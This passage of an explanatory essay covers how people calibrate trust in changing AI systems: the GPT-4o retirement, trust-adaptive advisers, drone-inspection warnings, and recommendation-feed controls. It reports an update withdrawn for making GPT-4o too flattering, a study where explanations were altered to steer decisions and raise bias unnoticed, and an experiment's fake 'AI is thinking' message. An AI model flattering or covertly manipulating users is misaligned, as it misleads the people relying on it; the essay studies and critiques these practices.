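Many also objected to having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Lai found language about rights, consent or choice in 52% of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15% of the posts with little or no language about losing a choice. But the first group had only 31 posts, and the 381 accounts in the whole sample averaged nearly four posts each, so a few determined people could have produced much of the difference. Everyone in the sample had also used a protest hashtag,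 which users who liked GPT-5 or never noticed the change had little reason to do.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives a history of the dispute over GPT-4o and analyses 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Even after GPT-4o returned, users who selected it could not be sure it was the model answering them. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. There may be good safety reasons for this, but someone who has learned when to trust one model needs to know when a different one is answering, especially in conversations like these.

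There was also a case for replacing GPT-4o. According to Wu, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update because it made the model too flattering, and later said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. Some of the trust that users lost may therefore have been over-reliance. The compatibility score measures only whether an update preserves right answers, and in the assembly-line game nobody could dispute which answers were right. When an assistant comments on someone's novel or marriage, users may count a flattering answer as right, and an update that preserved every answer they approved of would also preserve the flattery.

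OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Notice gives people time to try the new model on familiar tasks while they can still compare it with the old one, but it doesn't remove the sense of loss. Anthropic announced the retirement of three Claude 3 models in May 2025 and shut them off two months later. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral that about 200 people held for them in a San Francisco warehouse.

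Software developers have more control, because they can choose a dated version of some models that doesn't change until the company retires it. But Wu found that OpenAI had never released a dated version of the later GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT. Lai suggests that companies offer archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

### An update for everyone and learning about one person

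GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on a known date, and users could compare their experiences and complain together. A device that learns about one person changes in small steps, usually without an announcement, and each user's device changes differently. The maker can't test all these changes in advance, as it can test a single update for everyone. If the device is an insulin pump, a regulator may also review that single update.

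Bansal's experiment is closer to the case of GPT-5, because the adviser changed once, abruptly, and learned nothing from the player. The result shows that a user can lose by relying on outdated knowledge of a system even as the system improves, and this should apply however the system improves. The experiment didn't test whether people cope better with many small changes than with one large one. Small changes cause fewer new mistakes at a time, but they give the user no particular moment to start checking again.

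Small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose a device updates itself every night, and each version gets right 99% of the cases the previous one got right. If the new mistakes always fall on different cases and no later version corrects them, after 30 nights the device gets right only 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of what it got right at the start. A developer who compares each version only with the previous night's will find nothing alarming, but the user is affected by the total change since the version she last got to know.

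An adaptive device may also have an advantage over the adviser in the game because it can learn from overrides. People mostly override a device when they already doubt it, so correcting those decisions need not affect the ones they trust. But a correction may have effects beyond the mistake it fixes, as it did in the topic models. Players in the game also learned the result of each decision immediately, whereas a thermostat's owner may take months to notice a wrong one.

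In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues adapted the compatibility penalty to individual users. They imagine a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises her software's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers it to 60% for facial moles. The ordinary compatibility score weights every kind of mole equally, so this update could score highly. Their method gives extra weight during training to cases from the user's own history, particularly those the old version got right. It tries several weightings and keeps the one that works best for that user on cases set aside for this comparison.

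They tested the method on existing records, including students' answers to exercises, which the software had to predict. The method improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average, and by about 300% for one student. In one set of results, the balance became slightly worse for three of the ten students.

No live users took part, so the tests can't show whether anyone would have trusted the software more appropriately. The researchers also shuffled each person's records before dividing them into training and test cases, because the method needs future cases to resemble past ones. That assumption fails when someone changes jobs or has a baby, which is when an adaptive device has the most to relearn. A more direct test would give some players an adviser that learns from their overrides and others an adviser that reaches the same accuracy in a single update.

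## Advisers that estimate how much the user trusts them

People may not realise that their trust in an adviser is out of date until it leads to a loss. Several research groups have therefore built advisers that track how much a person relies on them and change what they show when that reliance looks wrong. The learned profile can be as small as one number, the person's current level of trust.

### Thirty problems, with a rating after each

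In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants each worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the adviser's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the right answer, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the adviser to help them, based on everything they had seen so far.

Some participants were graduates, who got 67% of two-option school science questions right on their own. Others were doctors, who got 74% right when choosing among four diagnoses for an invented patient. The adviser was a simulation that was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately. For some of the science questions, the researchers used an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time.

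The researchers looked only at problems where the adviser disagreed with the participant's first answer, because participants almost always kept their answer when the adviser agreed. Over-reliance was the share of wrong advice that participants switched to, and under-reliance was the share of correct advice that they didn't switch to. Both depended heavily on the trust participants had reported one problem earlier. Doctors accepted 26% of the adviser's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

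Srinivasan and Thomason interpret this as a bias that clouds people's judgement, but some of it follows from the definitions. A doctor who accepts more advice of every kind will accept more wrong advice and reject less right advice, even if she judges each case as well as before. The sum of the two rates, which the researchers call total inappropriate reliance, is more informative. If she accepts a share a of the right advice and a share w of the wrong advice, then

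total inappropriate reliance = (1 − a) + w = 1 − (a − w)

Someone who accepts advice at random has a total of 100%, no matter how much she accepts. The total falls only if she gets better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Arguing for the advice, or against it

In the next experiments, the adviser adjusted its advice to the participant's last rating. If the rating was 4 or lower, the adviser added a supporting explanation of three or four sentences, and the participant then had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. If the rating was 9 or 10, the adviser kept its answer but added a counter-explanation, which gave a reason or two why the answer might be wrong. In one case, it argued for a diagnosis of laryngitis but added that pain in the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis.

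The ranges below cover the two science settings and the doctors. They compare the adjusted adviser with one that never changed, at moments when trust was low or high. The paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points.

| | Supporting explanations, low trust | Counter-explanations, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| The error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
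| Total inappropriate reliance | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

Explanations helped less when the adviser always showed them. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, and constant counter-explanations made users of the overconfident adviser do worse at moments of high trust than no explanations did. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always get supporting explanations see many misleading ones and stop believing them. People made their best decisions overall when the adviser gave supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust.

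The researchers also tested delays. Making highly trusting participants wait 10 seconds after they saw the advice reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions. Participants with low trust instead saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice appeared, and this did not reduce under-reliance. The two delays weren't equivalent, because only the first gave people time to consider the advice. The researchers did not test a plain pause after the advice on people with low trust. Since the supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, some of their benefit may have come from the wait.

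### The same test with a language model

In the last experiment, a real model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, replaced the simulation. It answered each science question ten times, giving its reasoning each time, and the most common answer became the advice. If eight of the ten runs gave that answer, the displayed confidence was 80%. For a user with low trust, the program added the reasoning from one of those runs. For a user with high trust, it added the reasoning from a run that reached the other answer, if there was one.

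| | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Total inappropriate reliance, both extremes | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Correct final decisions, both extremes | 58.4% | 67.8% |

By the formula above, people without the adjustment accepted right advice only about 16 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With the adjustment, the gap was about 32 points. So the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, as well as pushing them towards accepting or rejecting it, though even people with the adjustment were still poor at spotting errors.

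Each group had only 30 people, and the figures pool all the moments of extreme trust, so a few very trusting or very doubtful participants may have supplied much of the data. In the earlier explanation experiments, the researchers also calculated an average for each person and found similar trends, but in most groups fewer than ten people had enough of these moments to be included.

### Guessing the rating

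Few people would rate a chatbot after every answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of the session. One method updates a running score after each problem:

new score = r × result + (1 − r) × old score

The result is 1 if the adviser was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how quickly old results lose influence. With r at 0.2 and a starting score of 0, two right answers raise the score to 0.36, and one wrong answer then lowers it to 0.09. This rule is close to the equation for lagging trust in Lee and See's review, but uses the latest result in place of the system's capability.

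The score had a correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings. The best of the five methods, a regression trained on 45 other sessions, reached 0.51. None had an F1 score above 0.5, out of 1, for detecting moments of low or high trust. An assistant that relied on such a detector would often argue for its answer to someone who already believed it. Asking people directly may do less harm than expected, since participants who never rated their trust made about as many correct decisions as those who did.

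### Warnings triggered by the user's choices

Okamura and Yamada had already built a system that needs no ratings, described in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020). Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to check for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the photograph themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% of the time in a thunderstorm. The researchers told participants that people inspecting by eye are right about 75% of the time.

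The system treats over-trust as relying on the machine when the user would do better herself. It works in four steps:

1. It estimates which of the two is currently more likely to be right. In the experiment the weather decided this: the machine in sunshine, the person in a storm.
2. It records the user's choice. If she picks automatic inspection, it infers that she thinks the machine is better at the task than she is.
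3. If she picked the machine when she was the better inspector, it flags the choice.
4. If it also flagged at least one of her previous two choices, it displays a warning.

A single use of automatic inspection in a storm therefore brings up no warning, but a second use within three checkpoints brings one up just after the user presses the button. Okamura and Yamada tried four kinds of warning. The table covers the 116 people who got far enough along the route. It leaves out another 78 who steered the drone away from the checkpoints and ran out of time.

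| Warning | People | Inspected by eye, good weather | Inspected by eye, storm | Correct, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The group without warnings barely changed its behaviour, even though the screen went dark, thunder sounded and a gauge showed that the automatic inspection had become unreliable. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea," had the largest effect, perhaps because it was the only warning that mentioned the choice.

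The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, though people who got the message were significantly better at telling potholes from clear road than those without warnings. People who looked for themselves in the later part of the storm were right about 88% of the time, so inspecting 22% of checkpoints by eye should give about 58% correct, and inspecting 63% should give about 74%. The actual scores were close to these estimates, at 60% and 72%. Probably the improvement was real and the groups were too small to confirm it.

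*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, a dissertation (Okamura, 2020), reports two more experiments. In one, the weather changed twice, and some of the 70 participants got the written message as a warning of under-trust as well as over-trust. Among those who went from sunshine to storm and back, people who got warnings inspected 19%, then 50%, then 22% of the checkpoints by eye, while people who got none inspected 23%, 28% and 26%. When the storm came first, people without warnings caught up by the second storm, so the warnings may mostly help people learn sooner what they would learn anyway.

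In the other experiment, participants steered with the help of an autopilot that they could override at any time. Those who got no warnings strayed 3.5 metres from the course on average, further than the autopilot did by itself (2.7 metres). Those who got warnings strayed 2.4 metres. With 32 people, the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

### Two meanings of too little trust

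Both teams try to correct misplaced trust, but they would sometimes disagree about who has it. The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* were right 74% of the time on their own, and their adviser was right 71% of the time. So under the drone's rule, a doctor who generally preferred her own diagnosis would not be under-trusting the adviser, but Srinivasan and Thomason's adviser would start giving her arguments for its diagnosis as soon as her trust rating fell to 4. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that their thresholds are crude, and note that high trust may do little harm when the adviser is much more accurate than its user.

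*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that an intervention works only if it helps people recognise the doubtful cases. A single trust rating can't identify those cases, so someone who gives a 9 will see reasons for doubt beside right answers as well as wrong ones. The fall in total inappropriate reliance suggests that people could still use those reasons to tell the two apart.

Another weakness of the drone's rule is that it treats every choice as reflecting a belief about who performs better. A participant short of time might have chosen automatic inspection because it was quicker. Okamura gives the example of a driver who takes the wheel because driving is fun, and proposes adding such preferences to the calculation, but the system would then have to learn them too. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) replaces the fixed rule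 with a model that predicts a person's reliance from her history with the system. Such a model could capture more of these differences between people, but it would be harder for her to check.

### Raising trust that the system has not earned

A system that can predict which explanation will persuade a doubtful user to accept good advice can also persuade her to accept bad advice. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) demonstrated both uses. The researchers trained models of how people respond to recommendations and explanations, then altered the explanations to steer people's decisions. Changes made with good intentions improved decisions in most of the tasks, while changes made with bad intentions increased people's bias against a protected group. Participants generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations in either case.

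A company that wants people to use its assistant more could misuse the method by showing supporting explanations to doubtful users but not showing counter-explanations to trusting ones. Each explanation might be accurate, but together they would only increase users' reliance on the assistant.

Some of the material in *Adjust for Trust* is uncomfortable because it misrepresents how the AI worked. The researchers had GPT-4o write a convincing case for every option, "even if you don't believe" it was correct. The simulated adviser picked its answers by a weighted draw, so these paragraphs couldn't describe how it had reached them. The screen also said that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning. Srinivasan and Thomason say in the paper that they do not condone manipulating users by misrepresenting what an AI believes. The thinking message didn't reduce under-reliance, so designers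 can drop it without losing any benefit.

The researchers mainly defend the adjustments by saying they are meant to make people think when trust is getting in the way, not to force a particular decision. The fall in total inappropriate reliance supports this, at least where the designers wanted users to decide well. The researchers also defend showing explanations selectively, because constant explanations can cause over-reliance, but add that this may not suit every setting. They want developers to tell users that the assistant is modelling their trust, but they did not test whether the adjustments still work on people who know about them.

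In Okamura's design, users don't know that part of the system monitors their choices. Okamura explains that this monitor has no visible identity, so users never have to decide whether to trust it. This avoids a practical complication, but a user who gets bad warnings has nothing to blame or switch off. In the dissertation, Okamura suggests giving the monitor a visible form in future work.

### When nobody learns the right answer

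Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that most real settings lack the feedback their participants got after every problem. A doctor may not learn for weeks whether a diagnosis was right, or may never learn if the patient goes elsewhere. Her trust in the adviser will then depend partly on how often its diagnoses match her own. If she rejects a correct diagnosis and never learns of the mistake, she may trust the adviser less.

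The drone experiments didn't reveal the right answers either, so warnings can change behaviour without them. But the system still needed information on whether the person or the machine was better at that moment, which the researchers could arrange by controlling the weather in the simulation. Outside a simulation, someone would have to measure how well each performs, and a system that overestimated its own reliability would warn people whose caution was sensible.

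### Letting the user see the adjustment and refuse it

A label such as "Shown because you rated your trust 3 out of 10" could explain to a doctor why a particular paragraph is on her screen, which a general notice that the assistant models trust would not do. She should also be able to correct the estimate and to open the opposing argument whatever her rating. In suggestion mode, the adviser would offer an argument and show it only if she asked. No experiment described here has tested these controls.

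*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a prototype chatbot that shows its user an estimate of her trust, an estimate of its own trustworthiness and the gap between them. If it estimated her trust at 0.8 and its trustworthiness at 0.6 (invented figures, like the threshold here), the gap would exceed a threshold of 0.15, and the chatbot would report over-trust and warn her. The trust estimate comes mostly from whether she accepts the chatbot's answers, and the trustworthiness estimate from an observer's notes on events in the conversation.

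Ding and colleagues ran only 15 sessions and didn't test whether the display improves decisions. They found faults in their own design. The estimate of trustworthiness starts from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the user's task, so she could adjust her trust to match a number that has little to do with her question. The design also prescribed explanations for over-trust, but corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases the researchers observed.

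A further safeguard is to limit what the explanations may contain. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that automation researchers consider trust appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) suggests checking this by changing the system's quality and seeing whether people's trust changes with it. An explanation written to be convincing for any option would probably fail this test, because it reads just as well when the advice is wrong. The LLaMA version has a better chance of passing, since it could show a counter-argument only if some of the model's own runs had disagreed.

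Designers can easily let users turn the adjustment off, but the users who most need it may be the most likely to do so. A user who rates the adviser 10 out of 10 has little reason to ask for arguments against its advice, and would probably skip the 10-second pause if she could. A designer could let her turn off the pause and occasionally show her which wrong answers she has accepted since, as long as someone has identified them.

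## Recommendation feeds and the buttons meant to steer them

The advisers in the trust experiments adjusted to a few dozen choices by consenting study participants. A recommendation feed is the stream of posts or videos that appears when someone opens Facebook, TikTok or YouTube. It adjusts to what its user watches, taps and scrolls past, often over years. Most platforms also provide buttons such as "Not interested", so users can state a preference instead of leaving the platform to infer it.

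### From viewing time to a ranking

A platform has far more material than anyone could look at, so its software first gathers candidates, for instance from accounts the user follows and from videos that people with similar histories have watched. It then predicts how long she would watch each one, whether she would press "like", and whether she would skip it. It combines these predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring candidates at the top of her feed. Her response becomes new data for the next round.

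The platform decides what goes into the score. *Yourfeed* (2022) describes Facebook's ranking as aimed at engagement (clicks, likes, comments and so on) and TikTok's as aimed at dwell, the time a person spends on each item. Both rankings rely on implicit input.

Suppose a feed uses this formula, with invented weights:

score = expected seconds of viewing + 30 × chance of a like − 20 × chance of a skip

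| Video | Expected viewing | Chance of a like | Chance of a skip | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-crash compilation | 55 s | 5% | 20% | 52.5 |
| Guitar lesson | 40 s | 30% | 50% | 39 |
| Friend's holiday | 20 s | 40% | 30% | 26 |

The formula ranks the crash compilation first, though the user might well choose the guitar lesson if somebody asked her what she wanted to see this evening. Every prediction in the table could still be correct, because she does watch crashes for longer, but the formula has no term for whether she is glad afterwards. Once the compilation is at the top, she watches more crash videos, which raises the prediction for the next one.

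*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people often said they wanted variety or opposing viewpoints, while recommenders prioritized their past engagement. But stated preferences are not always a better guide than behavior. A user may sincerely ask for guitar lessons and then find that she never wants to watch one after work.

### What Facebook left out

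Many users once had no idea that a ranking existed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to resemble the US population in gender, age, race and income. The researchers asked them whether an imaginary public story from a friend called Sarah would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook filtered anything and expected to see the story. When they missed a friend's post, they assumed they had scrolled too quickly or not logged in often enough.

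The researchers then opened FeedVis, a program they had built to compare two lists. One held everything the participant's friends had posted over a week or less, and the other held only what Facebook had put in the feed. A second screen sorted friends by the share of their posts that appeared in the feed.

Surprise and anger were common. Some participants had believed that certain friends never posted or had left Facebook. One of them said, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person." This is an unusual kind of over-reliance, in which users took the feed as a complete record of what their friends were doing and blamed the friends for what was missing.

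Participants could also rearrange the results. They moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility but changed only 17% of the individual posts they judged, probably because they were seeing the posts themselves rather than just a name. Someone who sees her brother's name thinks he should always appear, but when she sees his posts, she may find that half are birthday greetings to people she has never met. Much of what Facebook had hidden was of this sort, and by the end 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filter.

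The 15 people who already knew about the filter used Facebook more actively than the others. They opened it about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven, and all of them had tried to adjust their feed through its settings. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group also knew, because Facebook showed them how many people each of their posts had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people learn about an algorithm through active use rather than mere exposure. The reverse may also be true, since people who know about a filter have a reason to look for its settings.

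Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were as satisfied with the feed as before or more so, and 21 had started trying to influence it. Six were less satisfied. One of these said, "I don't really trust the News Feed," and another had given up Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. Their loss of trust was at least partly justified, because the feed had omitted posts they wanted and, before the study, they had not known to look for them elsewhere. The study had no comparison group and participants reported their own behaviour, so it is unclear how much FeedVis changed what they did.

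### Mozilla tests four buttons

Knowing about a filter helps a user only if she can change what it does. YouTube's help pages told users there were "several ways to influence these recommendations", according to Lodewick (2022) in *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want*. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested four of these methods for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Their 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded nearly 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022.

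Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains the experiment. The extension added a button labelled "Stop Recommending" to every video, and the researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five groups. In four groups the button sent YouTube one kind of feedback: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the control group it sent nothing. (A sixth group never saw the button.)

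The researchers paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. If the two videos were too similar, the researchers counted the later one as a bad recommendation. One volunteer, for example, rejected a video listing frightening endings to horror films and was later recommended one listing frightening openings, from the same channel. Research assistants judged the similarity of about 40,000 pairs, and the team used their judgements to train a model that estimated similarity for the rest.

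| Feedback sent | Bad recommendations prevented | Bad recommendations per 1,000, if the same share applied to the whole feed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 13 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 16 |
| Dislike | 12% | 20 |
| Not interested | 11% | 20 |

The middle column comes from pairs that an early version of the model picked for checking, and Mozilla warns that the raw rates among those pairs don't represent all recommendations. The last column is a rough conversion based on the control group's overall rate of 2.3%. Because that rate applies to each rejected video separately, someone who has rejected ten videos on unrelated subjects could find that as many as 230 of her next 1,000 recommendations resemble one of them.

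The "Don't recommend channel" button has a more specific purpose, and it came closer to achieving it. In the control group, 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected video's own channel, compared with 0.1% with the button, a reduction of about three-quarters. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel through a search, which could have cancelled their request, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every remaining recommendation.

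In the experiment, the buttons' effect stayed about the same from the first week to beyond the fourth, and bad recommendations became rarer over time. Volunteers nevertheless often thought that the effect wore off. One removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from the watch history, but over the following months YouTube recommended it again, along with dozens of videos about people who had eaten or drunk something unwise. "The algorithm seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long," another participant told Mozilla. Users notice the unwanted videos that return, but they can't see which ones YouTube would have recommended if they hadn't used the buttons.

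The extension also made feedback easier to give, since it took one click, while YouTube's own controls took at least two from a recommendation. Volunteers who had the extra button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, and those without it about 37 times. This difference was not statistically significant because people varied so much, but it became significant when the heaviest users were left out (50 against 23). So part of the reason people seldom correct a feed is that doing so is a nuisance.

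### YouTube's reply

A YouTube spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the study "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work", as Tubefilter (2022) reported. The company also said its tools act on a particular video or channel, not a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*.

This is a fair objection to part of the result. A person who dislikes one film trailer may have nothing against trailers, and a platform that dropped a whole subject after one click would often be wrong. Mozilla's measure counted any sufficiently similar video as a failure, even one from a channel the user had never rejected. But the objection doesn't explain why videos from rejected channels still appeared. It also implies that YouTube's software treats "Not interested" as a comment on one video, when many users press it to mean "no more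 of this".

Even when a platform counts feedback, the user may see no change. If a dislike takes 10 points off similar videos in the invented feed, the next crash compilation drops from 52.5 to 42.5 and still comes first, ahead of the guitar lesson at 39. The penalty would have to exceed 13.5 points to change the order. With a smaller penalty, she sees the same order as if the platform had ignored her dislike.

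Tubefilter also cautions that the volunteers chose to install the extension, so they may not be typical, and that Mozilla competes with Google, which owns YouTube. Self-selection limits how far the percentages apply to other people, although random assignment still makes the comparison between the buttons fair. Mozilla's competition with Google is a reason to look hard at its definition of a bad recommendation, the part of the study most open to dispute.

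Some participants had given up on the buttons and watched videos while logged out or through a VPN (which disguises a user's location), according to Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*. Ricks told Engadget that platforms could be "asking people what they want" instead of just watching them.

Since August 2023, YouTube's home page has not recommended videos to users who have turned off their watch history and have little earlier viewing on record. Users can easily check that this setting works, which they can't do with a dislike. But it removes all recommendations, so it doesn't help someone who only wants to avoid certain videos, such as those of car crashes.

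### Sliders that do nothing

Mozilla's control group pressed a button that had no effect on YouTube. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues used interviews and an online experiment to study how people respond to such controls. Participants read a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to set how popular the posts were. For some of them, the slider only shuffled the posts.

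People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When a control did not do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, like the Nest owner who assumed it was his fault when his thermostat stopped learning. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. If that were typical, a platform could please its users with a useless slider, and a satisfaction survey would not show that the slider did nothing.

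A later and larger experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), including Vaccaro, gave 762 American adults a Twitter-style feed to browse for 60 seconds. Some had no control, some had a working popularity slider, and some had a slider that shuffled the posts. Another group had a button that only swapped the first two threads, to test whether clicking is pleasant in itself. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the seven-point scale.

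Fewer than a third of the people with a slider used it, which partly explains the small average. Those who did felt slightly more in control and, as a result, slightly more satisfied, even when the slider was fake. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance that someone would report feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Neither the swap button nor shuffling the feed without a slider had this effect. Hsu and colleagues think the best explanation is that people expected the slider to improve the feed and so felt that it had.

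The two experiments also differed in how people could reach new posts, which may matter more than psychology. The 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time, and moving even the fake slider brought up others, so people who disliked the first ten could use it to find something new to read. In the 2025 version, people could keep scrolling. Some of what looked like a placebo effect in 2018 may therefore have been the real benefit of getting new posts, even though the slider was labeled as doing something else.

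Another experiment with regular Twitter users also found little effect on satisfaction. People who had a slider but left it alone tended to say they felt more in control, but they did not enjoy the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that "in control" can mean either that a person could change the feed or that she has changed it. Surveys about control usually don't separate the two meanings.

A minute of browsing is very different from using a "Not interested" button, whose effects, if any, appear over days. The popularity slider changed the posts on the screen immediately. Users of a slower control have even less evidence of whether it works, so their expectations could influence their judgment of it more. Over months, they could also become disillusioned, as many of Mozilla's volunteers had.

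### Skipping songs they like

Users who distrust the buttons can try to steer a feed by changing the behaviour it records. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to measure how much people do this. They gave participants different information about how the player chose songs, and different incentives to care about its later choices. Participants told that the player relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons about 1.9 times as much as those told it relied mainly on listening time.

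In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they behave strategically on real platforms. Some ignore things they like because one click might bring many more like it. Several Facebook users in the 2015 study had done the same. "Sometimes I purposely don't interact with people," one told Eslami and colleagues. They also mention teenagers who put brand names in their posts because they thought Facebook ranked posts with commercial words higher.

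When listeners skip songs they like to keep the player from repeating them, a skip becomes weaker evidence of dislike. Suppose a listener hears 100 songs she dislikes and 100 she likes, and skips 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. The chance that she dislikes a skipped song is 80/90, or 89%. If she skips another 30 of the songs she likes to avoid repeats, the chance falls to 80/120, or 67%.

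Those extra skips misrepresent her opinion of the song that is playing, but they accurately signal that she wants less of the same next week. A recommender designed to predict her next skip should therefore treat the same skip differently from one designed to predict what she would like to hear in future. In either case, she misses a song she would have enjoyed, and she may gain nothing by it if she is wrong about how the player responds to skips.

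In *First I 'like' it, then I hide it*, Kirlik, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) collected ten such theories from 40 Facebook users. These theories are hard for users to test, because the feed also changes in response to new posts, other people's clicks and adjustments by the company. The participants in Cen's experiment had an advantage because the researchers told them what the player responded to.

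### A TikTok with more settings

Wu and colleagues designed an interface that would give this information to everyone. It looks like TikTok and has sliders for five kinds of data: demographics, searches, interactions such as clicks and viewing time, declared interests, and the activity of friends and similar users. A coloured icon on each video shows which kind contributed most to the recommendation. If a user turns up the slider for interactions, she should see more of the green icons that represent them. Another setting determines whether recent behaviour counts for more than old behaviour, and a diary links her actions to later changes in the feed.

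The design is more like the email sorter whose word weights users could edit than a "Not interested" button, though it gives coarser control than the sorter did. Reducing the weight of all viewing time would weaken the influence of both the crash videos and every guitar lesson the user had watched to the end.

Nineteen people tried the interface and discussed it in interviews. Their average rating of the system's transparency rose from 2.95 to 4.63. Some trusted the platform more because the controls existed, though they did not expect to use them. Others had new worries about privacy after seeing what a platform could know about them, which may be a sign that the explanation was working.

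The interface was a mock-up in a design program, which Wu and colleagues call a "provotype", a prototype meant to provoke discussion. It shows which explanations people find clear and welcome, but it had no real recommender behind it, so nobody could check whether an explanation was true or whether a slider changed a feed. Trust based on unused controls needs particular care, because a user can reasonably value a control she never uses only if it works.

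### Topic controls on Instagram and TikTok

Platforms have since introduced controls that let users adjust topics directly. In December 2025 Instagram launched Your Algorithm in the United States, starting with Reels, its short videos. It shows users part of their learned profile, a list of topics Instagram has inferred they are interested in, and lets them ask to see more or less of a topic or add their own. TikTok's Manage Topics has a slider for each of a set of broad subjects, such as sports or travel. Moving a slider down makes the subject appear less often but does not remove it.

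Topic controls let users give their opinion of a subject directly, which answers YouTube's objection that a click on one video doesn't show what the user thinks of its subject. They also save users from having to skip things they like. Their weakness is the choice of categories, since a slider marked "sports" gives little help to someone who enjoys football but can't bear videos of injuries.

Mozilla's experiment came before both controls, so its percentages don't apply to them. To test a topic slider the same way, researchers would need to give some people a working slider and others one that secretly does nothing, then count how often the unwanted subject appears in each group. Mozilla could run its test from outside the company because a browser extension can press YouTube's buttons and record its web pages, but an extension can't do this inside a phone app, where most people use TikTok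 and Instagram. The companies could easily run such a test themselves. Asking users whether they like the new slider would not be a substitute, as the fake sliders and, before them, Nest's placebo thermostat group showed.

### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must state which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. If there are several options, platforms must let users switch between them directly from the part of the service where the ranking appears.

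Article 38 covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological list of posts from accounts the user follows is one way to comply.

Neither article sets a standard for how well a feedback button must work. Article 27 requires a platform to describe the options it offers, so a company could comply by stating accurately that a dislike has little effect. Even that would be an improvement. Mozilla proposed similar wording for "Don't recommend channel", to tell users that the button reduces videos from that channel but that similar channels may still appear. Article 38 lets the user choose a feed that doesn't use her learned profile, but it doesn't give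 her a way to correct the profile. If she wants a personalized feed without car crashes, she still depends on whatever buttons the platform provides.

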